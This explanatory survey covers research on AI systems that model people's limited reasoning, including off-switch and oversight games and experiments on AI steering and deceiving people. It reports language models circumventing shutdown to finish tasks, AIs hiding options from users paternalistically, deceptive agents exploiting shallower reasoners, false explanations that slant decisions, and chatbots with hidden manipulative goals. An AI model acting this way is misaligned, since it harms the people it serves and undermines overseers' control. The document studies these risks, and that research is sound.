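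In their example, a user must run a command with one of two settings, called flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The AI can show her a full manual that gives the exact values, or a short one that only identifies the better flag. With the short manual, she expects the better flag to be worth 4 on average. The table shows what happens if she follows the logit rule with a precision of 1.

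| What she reads | Chance that she picks the better flag | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual, better flag worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Full manual, better flag worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full manual, both cases together | 87% | 3.86 |
| Short manual | 98% | 3.93 |

She chooses carelessly when the full manual shows that little is at stake. With the short manual, she can't tell which case she is in, so she chooses fairly carefully in both. Emmons and colleagues describe the full manual as more complicated and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the effort of reading it. The whole difference of 0.07 comes from how the logit rule responds to gaps in value.

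A low estimate of a user's rationality is not always a reason to tell her less. At a precision of 0.5, the full manual yields 3.71 and the short one 3.52, and the full manual is better at any precision below about 0.77. A user who errs that often benefits from knowing when the gap is large, because a mistake then does the most harm. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that in a single decision, extra information doesn't hurt a logit chooser if her precision is low enough.

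Doubt about a person's judgement can be a reason for an AI to tell her less when it knows things she doesn't. In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities with random values between 0 and 1, and its worth is their sum. She sees the first quality of every product, while the AI sees the second quality of two products and can hide products from her. When her precision is only 0.01, meaning she chooses almost at random, the AI does best by hiding four of the five products, which effectively makes the choice for her.

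If the AI hides four of the five products, she averages about 1.21, compared with 1.00 if she picks at random from all five. A perfectly reliable chooser who saw all five would average 1.33, so an AI that mistook her for a random chooser would make her worse off by hiding four.

### Clear communication or paternalism?

Paternalism means limiting someone's choices or information for her own good without her agreement. The short manual can seem too ordinary to count as paternalism, because it contains nothing false and people write summaries because readers do better without every detail. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows how the AI decides what to show can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones.

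But the user might want to know whether her choice matters. If the flags differ by 7, she may want to ask a colleague, and if they differ by 1, she may prefer to save her attention for something else. The example gives no value to asking a colleague, saving her attention, or understanding her own computer. The AI's claim to be acting for her good is weaker if it leaves out things that are good for her.

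Hiding four of five products from a shopper is much harder to defend as a summary than shortening a manual. A reader of the short manual still makes the decision that the full manual was about, but the shopper has no decision left to make. It also matters whether she knows that products are missing and can ask to see them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

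Doubt about human judgement can lead an AI to consult people more. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes an AI designed to leave people's choices open. Because people make mistakes, this AI has a reason to ask them for confirmation.

### Underrating and overrating people

An AI that underrates people will override decisions they would have made well, while one that overrates them will leave their mistakes uncorrected. The table shows both errors in the earlier example, where the action was worth +2 with probability 0.7 and –2 otherwise.

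| How often the person is right | AI's estimate | What the AI does | Result | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | Acts alone | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 90% | Asks | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Underrating people's judgement is worse here, but with other numbers overrating it could be far worse, as it would be for the toddler in the car. A stronger reason to worry about underrating is that the AI may never discover the error. An AI that asks people sees how their decisions turn out, so it can discover that it trusted them too much, but one that acts alone never sees what they would have decided, so its low estimate can last indefinitely.

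### What the models assume away

Most of these games assume that asking has no downside. If the person is right 80 percent of the time, asking yields 1.0 in the earlier example, but acting alone would be better if the interruption reduced that by 0.3. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for both the AI's question and the person's effort in checking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the original single-round game to many steps, in which the AI learns when to ask and the person chooses whether to check.

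The off-switch game also assumes that the AI can learn what is good for the person only from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, an AI might disable its switch, consult them and then decide. All the games assume that the AI is trying to maximise the person's good. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Finishing a task is a different motive from protecting someone from her own mistakes, so those experiments don't test the games' predictions.

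An AI can also be wrong about its own reliability. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that deference depends on the AI's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the AI in the earlier example is 70 percent sure that its actions are good, but only half of them are. It meets someone who is right 65 percent of the time, calculates that asking her would yield 0.7 and acting alone 0.8, and acts alone. Acting alone actually yields 0 on average, and asking her would have yielded 0.3. The AI couldn't tell from its calculation that her judgement was better than its own, because its mistaken confidence was one of the inputs.

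## How can an AI profit from knowing the limits of someone's reasoning?

The AI in an assistance game gains only when the person does. A seller's pricing system or a rival bidder can gain in other ways, some of which leave the person worse off. How much the person loses depends on both the rules of the game and the AI's prediction.

### Gaining with and without taking

As we saw earlier, an AI that always requests 17 in the 11–20 game earns 23 shekels on average against Arad and Rubinstein's students. The experimenter pays the bonus for requesting exactly one shekel less than the other player, so a student who requests 18 gets 18 whether the AI requests 17 and wins the bonus or requests 20 and gets no bonus.

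The students still do slightly worse against this AI, because its request also determines whether they win a bonus. The table compares this AI with one that ignores the prediction and plays the equilibrium mix against the same students.

| AI's strategy | AI's average | Students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| Always 17 | 23.0 | 18.3 |

The AI gains 2.7 shekels and the students lose 1.1. The students lose because those who request 17 or 18 can't win a bonus against an AI that never requests 18 or 19. Only the 6 percent who request 16 can win one. The students' loss is a side effect, since the AI would still earn 23 shekels if the experimenter compensated them.

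In the Traveler's Dilemma, which Arad and Rubinstein compare with their 11–20 game, the AI's gain does come from the other player. Each player requests between $180 and $300 and receives that amount, but whoever requests more pays $5 to the other. If an AI correctly predicts that someone will request $300, it can request $299 and get $304, while the person gets $295. If both had requested $300, each would have received $300, so the AI gains $4 by taking $5 from the person. The prediction takes no more skill than in the 11–20 game.

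### Lying to people who reason only a few steps

An AI that can send messages can also change what people expect. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' decision in 1944 to feign an attack on Calais and land in Normandy. If the Allies gave up nothing by telling this lie, it should not have fooled a perfectly rational German commander, who would know that they wanted to mislead him and would ignore whatever they said. Crawford argues that such a lie can work because some commanders may not reason that far.

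The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* assign numerical payoffs to the choice. The table shows the Allies' payoffs, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | –1 | 2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1 | –1 |

If everyone is rational, the Allies attack Calais 40 percent of the time, the Germans defend it 60 percent of the time, and the Allies gain 0.2 on average.

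Now suppose that a share *m* of German commanders believe what the Allies announce, while the rest are rational and know the Allies' strategy. The Allies can announce Normandy and attack Calais. This reverses the historical lie because an undefended Calais is worth more in this example. Believers defend Normandy and rational commanders defend Calais, so the Allies gain 2*m* − (1 − *m*), or 3*m* − 1. This is more than 0.2 only if *m* is above 40 percent.

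| Share of believers | Allies' average | Believer's average | Rational German's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | –0.2 | –0.2 |
| 70% | 1.1 | –2 | 1 |

When only 20 percent are believers, the rational commanders defend Calais often enough to bring the overall share back to 60 percent. The Allies then do no better than if everyone were rational, and the believers lose no more than anybody else. In Crawford's richer model, rational players exploit the others in some cases without falling for lies themselves, and in other cases their presence protects everyone. The model also includes commanders who assume every message is a lie, and the Allies can mislead them by telling the truth.

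The same reasoning applies to shoppers. If enough of them read the small print, hiding a fee may not be profitable for a seller who must offer everyone the same terms, so careless shoppers benefit too. But this protection depends on the seller not knowing which shoppers are careless. An AI that estimates each shopper's depth of reasoning can offer the terms with the hidden fee only to people it expects to miss it. Those people then get the terms they would get if nobody read the small print.

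### Auctions and side bets

A seller can also profit from bidders' mistaken beliefs about each other. In *Behaviorally Optimal Auction Design* (2009), Crawford, Kugler, Neeman and Pauzner studied sealed-bid auctions in which the seller knows how many steps the bidders reason. They found that level-k bidding changes the best reserve price (the lowest bid the seller accepts) in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. With level-k bidders, this auction also often raises more than any auction could raise from equilibrium bidders, a limit that Myerson derived in 1981.

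Suppose two people bid for a painting, and each person's value for it is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If both play the equilibrium, the best reserve price is $50, and the seller earns $41.70 on average. A level-1 bidder assumes that her rival picks a bid at random between $50 and $100. If the painting is worth $80 to her, she thinks a bid of *b* wins with probability (*b* − 50)/50, so she maximises her expected profit, (80 − *b*)(*b* − 50)/50, by bidding $65. In equilibrium, she would bid about $56.

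Two level-1 bidders bring the seller $47.90 on average, $6 above Myerson's limit. Their mistake also reduces their own earnings. Against another level-1 bidder, a bidder who values the item at $80 earns $12 on average by bidding $65, but would earn about $15 by bidding $52.50.

But the seller earns most of this extra money without predicting anything, since $50 is also the reserve price it would set for equilibrium bidders. A seller who knows that the bidders are level-1 earns the most by lowering the reserve to about $45, which raises revenue only to $48.20 and leaves bidders better off. So a seller can profit from people's errors and still treat them slightly better because it knows about those errors.

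Crawford and his colleagues also describe an unusual auction that exploits bidders' mistaken beliefs and can raise far more than Myerson's limit. A simple side bet shows how a seller can profit from such beliefs. With the reserve at $50, a level-1 bidder never bids above $75, even if the painting is worth $100 to her. But she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her rival will. The seller can offer her a ticket that pays $100 if the rival bids above $75. She would pay almost $50 for it, and it would never pay out. The seller would have no reason to offer this ticket without the prediction, so offering it is exploitation even by the strictest baseline.

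### A player too deep to imagine

A bidder who lost money on such tickets would eventually stop buying them, but learning from repeated play does not always protect people. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) shows how a player that reasons more deeply can use a shallower player's learning to deceive it.

The simulations use an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing.

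The receiver is a level-1 player. (Alon and colleagues count levels from –1, so they call it level 0.) It considers only senders who don't reason about it, and knows of three kinds:

- A random sender makes any of the 11 possible offers with equal probability.
- A sender with a low threshold wants to keep at least a tenth of the money.
- A sender with a high threshold wants to keep at least half.

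The receiver uses Bayes' rule to infer which kind of sender it faces. Senders with thresholds start with offers near zero and raise them when the receiver refuses, so refusing a few low offers is worthwhile. A random sender doesn't respond to refusals, so the best policy is to accept every offer.

This works well against the three kinds of sender, but a level-2 sender can simulate the receiver's whole calculation. It opens with a fairly high offer. A sender with a threshold would hardly ever do this, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The level-2 sender then lowers its offers sharply. Because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, the receiver still believes it is facing one and accepts. In the simulations, the receiver held this belief for all 12 rounds. Level-2 senders with a low threshold kept 40 percent more than the receiver expected, and those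 with a high threshold kept 70 percent more.

More rounds wouldn't necessarily help the receiver, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the explanations it already considers. Those don't include the true one, which is that the sender is simulating the receiver. The receiver could add level-2 senders to its list, but a level-3 sender could then deceive it in the same way. It can't add every level, because a complete model of a sender who models the receiver would have to contain itself. Alon and colleagues therefore argue that a player with a finite model can't correctly infer the intentions of a player with a deeper one.

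That result concerns players who rely entirely on such models. People can suspect a trick without being able to say what it is, and they can ask a friend or read a review. The result applies most directly to software that chooses by Bayesian inference over a fixed list of opponents, including an AI that negotiates for someone.

A buyer can also gain by reasoning more deeply than the seller. Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated buyers whose choices reveal their preferences to a seller in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. Buyers who understood this showed interest in an item they didn't want, so that the seller would charge less for the one they did. Sellers who modelled such buyers became sceptical of what the choices seemed to show. An honest buyer would then have more trouble showing a seller what she wants.

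### Noticing that nothing fits

Alon and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require the receiver to understand the trick. After every round, the receiver checks whether the sender's behaviour still fits any kind of sender it knows. If none fits, the receiver concludes that the sender is outside its model.

To check the pattern of offers, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each kind of sender and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a run of identical low offers usually shrinks more than a random sender's offers. The receiver also checks its total earnings against the total expected from each kind of sender.

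Suppose a sender offers 0.5 and then 0.1 five times, for a total of 1.0. No single offer looks suspicious, but the total does, because a random sender's six offers would add up to 3 on average and would total 1.0 or less only about once in 220 games.

Once the receiver has ruled out every kind of sender, it refuses all further offers. The receiver loses whatever it would still have earned, but the sender loses too. The sender's ability to simulate the receiver now helps the receiver, because the sender can foresee the refusals and has a reason to avoid causing them.

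With the defence switched on, level-2 senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and keep the receiver's total within the expected range. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. This fairer division doesn't always mean the receiver earned more, since refusing offers can make both sides poorer.

### Where the defence fails

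Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two checks, and none was best against every sender. With strict settings, the receiver often mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver and refused offers that would have averaged half the money. The threat was useless against such a sender, which doesn't respond to refusals. Deceptive senders with a high threshold cooperated only when the settings were lenient. Against deceptive senders with a low threshold, some settings left the receiver about as well off as with no defence, while others reduced its earnings by more than half.

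The receiver can't find the right settings for its defence by practising, because it can practise only against the senders it knows about. A deceiver who knows the checks can also calculate how much it can take without triggering them, so the defence limits its profit but doesn't stop it from deceiving.

Alon and colleagues also assume that any mismatch comes from an opponent who reasons more deeply. Outside a simulation, it could come from an ordinary mistake in the receiver's model. Their check on earnings can also react to a sender who is more generous than expected, although they note that it could be adjusted to ignore such cases. A person who treated every surprise as an attempt to exploit them would turn down many honest offers. Alon (2026), in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, reports that too much reasoning about other minds can lead to paranoid-like suspicion.

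The threat is also much weaker against a large company. In the ultimatum game, the sender has only one receiver, who can cut its income to zero. A shopping site with a million customers loses almost nothing when one leaves. Customers could threaten it only by acting together, or by having a regulator or a shared software assistant act for them.

### When the exploiter is wrong

An AI that exploits people relies on its model of them, and profits less when that model is wrong. The next table shows the average earnings from various requests in the 11–20 game against students in the basic version and those in the cycle version, where a request of 20 could also win a bonus.

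| AI's request | Basic version | Cycle version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 20.4 | 27.4 |
| 17 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 16 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| 15 | 16.2 | 15.8 |

An AI that learned from the basic version and kept requesting 17 in the cycle version would give up 6 shekels a game. In the basic version, reasoning one step too far hardly matters, but reasoning two steps too far leaves the AI with well under the 20 shekels it could have guaranteed itself. The language models that Zhang and Sarkar tested sometimes made errors of this size when they had to infer an opponent's depth of reasoning from past moves.

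These students weren't trying to outwit an AI. Someone who knew that the AI always requests 17 would request 16 and collect 36 shekels. The AI would still get its 17 in this game, but in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, being predictable would hurt it.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, simulates such a game. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and both players use it for 12 rounds. The row player may know which table it is, but the column player doesn't, and neither sees the payoffs until the end. The entries below are what the row player wins from the column player.

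| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table A, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Table A, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | –2 |
| **Table B, Top** | 0 | 4 | –2 |
| **Table B, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If an informed row player expects the column player to choose at random, it chooses Top in table A and Bottom in table B. A level-1 column player knows this, so when it sees Top, it infers that the table is A and chooses Middle, which holds the row player to 0. A level-2 row player with table A therefore chooses Bottom. The column player wrongly infers that the table is B, chooses Left, and loses 4.

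A level-3 column player recognizes the bluff and infers from Bottom that the table is A, so it chooses Right and wins 2. The bluffer can't model an opponent that reasons this deeply, so it attributes the unexpected choices to random error and keeps bluffing.

If the column player were level-3 with probability *q* and level-1 otherwise, bluffing would earn 4(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 4 − 6*q*, per round. Choosing Top in table A guarantees at least 0. Bluffing is therefore a reasonable gamble if *q* is below two thirds, but the level-2 player doesn't weigh this risk because it treats *q* as zero. Alon and colleagues designed their anomaly check to protect victims, but it also protected the overconfident bluffer. When given the check, the bluffer noticed that the column player was behaving strangely and went back to honest play, and both sides then earned 0.

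### Exploiting within limits

An AI can also limit its risk before anything goes wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, a 2007 paper by Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, proposes a way to do this in two-player zero-sum games. The designer chooses a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the AI prepares for an opponent who follows the human model with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever works best against the AI. The AI's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the human model when *p* is 1.

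Suppose an AI predicts that someone will play rock 60 percent of the time in rock-paper-scissors, and paper and scissors 20 percent each. A win is worth 1 and a loss –1.

| Value of *p* | AI's strategy | Average if the model is right | Average against the best possible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 to 0.83 | Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.27 | –0.33 |
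| Above 0.83 | Always paper | 0.40 | –1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the possible profit at one third of the risk. It never plays scissors, which loses to the predicted rock, but it plays rock often enough that an opponent who notices all the paper profits less by switching to scissors. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with an equal or better worst case earns more against the modelled opponent. They tested the method on Texas hold'em poker, where a program tuned to beat one opponent can lose badly to others.

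The designer must still choose *p*, which sets how far the method trusts the human model, and a poor choice can lead to large losses. The worst case is also a less useful guide outside zero-sum games. For a shop, the worst case is a customer who tries to harm it regardless of the consequences to themselves, and few customers behave that way.

The calculation doesn't limit the other player's losses. In rock-paper-scissors, the person loses exactly the 0.27 per round that the AI wins, and an operator who was holding back for fear of being outguessed now has less reason for restraint.

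## What have experiments shown about steering people?

In simulations, a player that reasons more deeply can deceive one that reasons less. People might be harder to fool than simulated players because they can sense that something is odd, or easier to fool because they get tired and distracted. Researchers have tested this by giving AI systems a target, such as a button to press or a product to buy, and measuring how many people choose it.

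### Rewards that go unseen

Designers of shops and websites usually influence choices with rules of thumb from psychology. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to test whether mathematical models of choice would work better. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) adapted the competition's task and used a neural network to learn a model of human choices from data.

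The researchers first fitted a small network to records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions, until it could predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second system by trial and error to steer the network toward a target. The network stood in for people because this training takes far more attempts than real people could provide. Finally, they used the steering system on new people. In two of their three experiments, the steering system also received the network's prediction of what each person would do next, based on that person's choices so far.

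In the reward task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times. Each choice produces a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, the steering system decides whether each square will pay, and it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. Its goal is to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The network had learned from 484 people in Dan and Loewenstein's data. The 157 new people who faced the steering system chose the target 70 percent of the time, although equal rewards would suggest 50 percent.

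To see how the system did this, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the network. The system put rewards on the target when the target was the likely choice, and used up the other square's rewards when that square was an unlikely choice. Suppose a person is 90 percent likely to choose the target on 25 turns, and the system puts a reward on both squares each time. On average, she will see 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. If she chooses the target 70 times in all, it will seem to give a reward about a third of the time, and the other square about a twelfth.

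The system also adapted to individual habits. Some simulated players would try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target. The system then put a reward on the other square, which they had just left.

The person in the example earns 25 cents, which is what she would have earned by staying with either square throughout, or on average by choosing at random. So the task demonstrates steering but not exploitation. The task also gave people little reason to be careful, because a wrong choice cost at most one cent. Quantal response models predict that people will often make mistakes that cost so little. Higher stakes might make people harder to steer, although they didn't make choices more reliable in Laury and Holt's experiment.

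### How much the human model mattered

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a steering system against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates what each option is worth and updates the estimate after every reward. This system put a few rewards on the target early and left most of the other square's rewards until late in the task. The table shows how often each system got simulated players to choose the target.

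| Steering system trained against | Used on simulated people | Used on simulated Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 76% | 55% |
| Simulated Q-learners | 58% | 74% |

Each system lost most of its ability to steer when it faced the other kind of learner. A system built on the assumption that people learn like a textbook algorithm would have steered them only slightly. This is good evidence that the system succeeded because its model matched how people learn, although Dezfouli and colleagues ran this comparison only in simulation. Real people were also somewhat harder to steer than the network that imitated them, at 70 percent compared with 76 percent. They may have differed from the people whose choices were used to train the network, or the steering system may have created situations that the training data didn't cover.

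### Slips of attention and misplaced trust

The second experiment tested attention. Each person saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, but not for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The steering system could change when the rare shapes appeared, but not how many. It received no information about the individual, so everybody faced a schedule designed for people in general.

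The system put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to press the bar by mistake. It couldn't put them all there, because people would then have been alert for them. The 139 people who faced this schedule made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random.

Two extra errors in 350 is a small effect, and Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 errors or more. But the result shows that a system can cause mistakes by changing only the timing of a task, without any information about the person doing it.

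The third experiment was a ten-round trust game, with a person as the investor and the steering system as the trustee. In each round, the investor receives 20 units, worth one cent each, and may send some or all of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. If the investor sends all 20 units, the trustee receives 60. The investor then gets back 30 if the trustee returns 50 percent, but only 15 if it returns 25 percent, which is less than she sent.

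Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. They then trained two steering systems against it, one to earn as much as possible for itself and the other to make both players' total earnings equal.

The selfish system, which played with 209 people, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75 percent to encourage larger investments. The fair system played with 155 people. When they invested about half their money, it returned about 30 percent of the tripled amount, leaving both sides with roughly 20 units. It also repaid small early investments generously, because no repayment can equalise earnings when the investor sends fewer than 5 units.

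Both systems achieved their goals. The selfish one earned significantly more than either the fair one or the random trustee, and the fair one left the smallest gap between the two players' earnings. The same model of people could therefore be used for opposite aims, as in the ticket example.

The selfish system may not have needed a model of people. A person can also work out that building trust and then betraying it is profitable. The experiment compared the system with a trustee that repaid at random, so it doesn't show whether the system would take more than a selfish human would.

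### False reasons for real recommendations

AI advisers often give reasons for their recommendations. If one predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000 a year, for example, it might show that her education raised its estimate and her working hours lowered it. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tests whether a system that predicts users' decisions can change those decisions by altering the reasons it shows.

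Each participant in the experiments judged either whether someone had a high income, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. For each case, an AI gave a recommendation and showed scores for how much each feature or word had counted toward it. Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task, then fitted a small network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. The network predicted correctly 65 to 79 percent of the time.

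They then searched for scores that the network predicted would lead people to the intended decision. The search started from random numbers and ignored how the AI had reached its recommendation, so the explanations were false. The scores only had to add up in favour of the recommendation. For example, if education counts +0.05 toward a high income and occupation counts –0.04, the total still favours a high income, but a reader might think the evidence is weak and reject the recommendation.

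In the harmful version, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair. They steered people toward judging, for example, that men had high incomes and women didn't, and that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. They measured unfairness by comparing how often people wrongly answered yes about each group, and how often they wrongly answered no. Using both measures on four tasks gave eight comparisons between false explanations and ordinary ones. Decisions became clearly more unfair in three of them, one each for income, reoffending and biased text, and a fourth result was borderline. Even the least accurate network, which predicted 65 percent of decisions about biased text, produced one of the clear effects.

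In the helpful version, the target was a statistical combination of people's own judgement and the AI's recommendation. This combination was generally more accurate than either alone. The altered explanations made people more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was the toxic text task, where people given ordinary explanations were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

People didn't seem to notice that the explanations were false, whether helpful or harmful, and rated them about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. But each person saw only one kind and couldn't check it against what the AI had done, so we don't know whether they would have noticed a difference if they had seen both. The helpful explanations were as false as the harmful ones. People who made better decisions because of them still came away with a wrong idea of how the AI worked,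 which could mislead them the next time they had to judge whether to trust it.

The experiments don't measure how much the human model contributed to the effect, because no group saw slanted explanations made without it. Li and Yin cite an earlier study in which Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people into trusting an AI with false explanations written by hand.

### Chatbots with hidden goals

A chatbot can steer people without a separate model of how they choose. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary problems with GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, while others chose how to handle emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers were one that didn't exist, an overpriced one, and one with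 a low initial price but continuing fees.

People rated the four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had a hidden goal, with 100 points for getting the person to favour a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows the percentage of cases in which people changed their preferences and the percentage of people who said afterwards, without being asked, that they had noticed signs of a hidden motive.

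| | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Products: switched to the good option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28% | 12% | 13% |
| Products: noticed signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13% | 29% |
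| Emotional problems: noticed signs of a hidden motive | 3% | 8% | 10% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for products, including 36 percent instead of 28 for the helpful chatbot.)

The effects are large, and the comparison with a helpful chatbot shows that they did not come simply from having a long conversation. The list of tactics made no difference to how many people switched, although more people who chose products noticed something wrong. Most people in every group still called their chatbot helpful.

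But participants lost nothing by choosing badly, because they were choosing for an imaginary shopper whose needs and budget the researchers had written. Someone spending their own money might check whether the tracker exists. Participants also gave their final ratings soon after the conversation, so we don't know how long the effect would have lasted.

### Manipulation or ordinary persuasion?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, which used real payments. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People gave their opinion on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards, and gave their opinion again.

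Both the model and the cards gave arguments for one side. In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. The table shows how many people who started on the opposing side changed their minds, and how many then committed some of their bonus to their final choice, for example by donating to a campaign. The percentages come from the study's counts.

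| | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policies and investments, the model clearly changed more minds than the cards did, but on health it did so only when instructed to manipulate. The increase in people who committed money was statistically significant only for investments, and even there it was much smaller than the increase in people who changed sides.

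The 62 percent who invested after talking to the manipulative model may have chosen sensibly. In the American version of the investment task, people were told that a $1 bonus would become $2 if their chosen strategy did well and 50 cents if it did badly. Investing makes money on average unless a bad result is at least twice as likely as a good one.

The cards also make a weaker comparison than a helpful chatbot would. A conversation lets someone ask questions and hear more arguments, so it might change more minds even if the model argued honestly. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may explain the strong results for investments, where talking to the model may have let people explore the details more deeply than reading the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users, and that persuasiveness makes the model's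 effect look smaller for health.

More manipulation didn't reliably bring more influence. In the conversations about policy, 30 percent of the model's messages contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use such techniques, compared with 9 percent when it wasn't. Yet about the same number of people changed their minds either way. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be persuaded. The model may have used these appeals more with people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that the appeals backfire.

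These results suggest that a language model can persuade people largely by arguing well for one side. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual information mattered most and tailoring messages to the individual added little. But they also cite Matz and colleagues, who found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive than general ones.

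Sabour and colleagues' experiment can't settle this disagreement. All the chatbots received each person's results from a short personality test, but only the manipulative ones were told to work out the person's beliefs and weaknesses. They therefore differed from the helpful chatbot in both their goal and how they reasoned about the person. A better test would give two chatbots the same hidden goal and let only one use what it knows about the person. Any difference in their effect on people would measure how much the model of the person contributed.

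A model of people that works in one country may fail in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons by Akbulut and colleagues, people in India changed their beliefs or acted on them at significantly different rates from people in Britain or the United States.

### Harm from how advice is worded

An AI can also influence people in ways nobody intended. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (August 2026), Cheng, Chan and colleagues studied whether the wording of accurate advice can lead people to worse decisions. For instance, a doctor might choose differently after reading that 70 percent of patients improve than after reading that 30 percent suffer side effects.

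In one experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the American medical licensing exam. Each person read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 46 to 58 percent. People switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.8 percent of cases, but they switched from wrong to right far more often.

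| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) | 10.7% | 2.7% |

Some of the harm came from wrong advice, but even when the model's answer was correct, 5.6 percent of people who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In one case, a participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no other problem. After reading in the model's analysis that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, the participant changed the answer. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, because the analysis made a possible harm stand out.

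The participants' explanations are only weak evidence of bias. The most common pattern, in 59 percent of the explanations the researchers classified, was deferring to the AI as an expert. Deferring is often sensible for someone who gets 46 percent of the questions right and is reading an analysis by GPT-5.1, which got 87 percent right. Some people might also have changed their answers on a second look without advice, but no group took the test that way.

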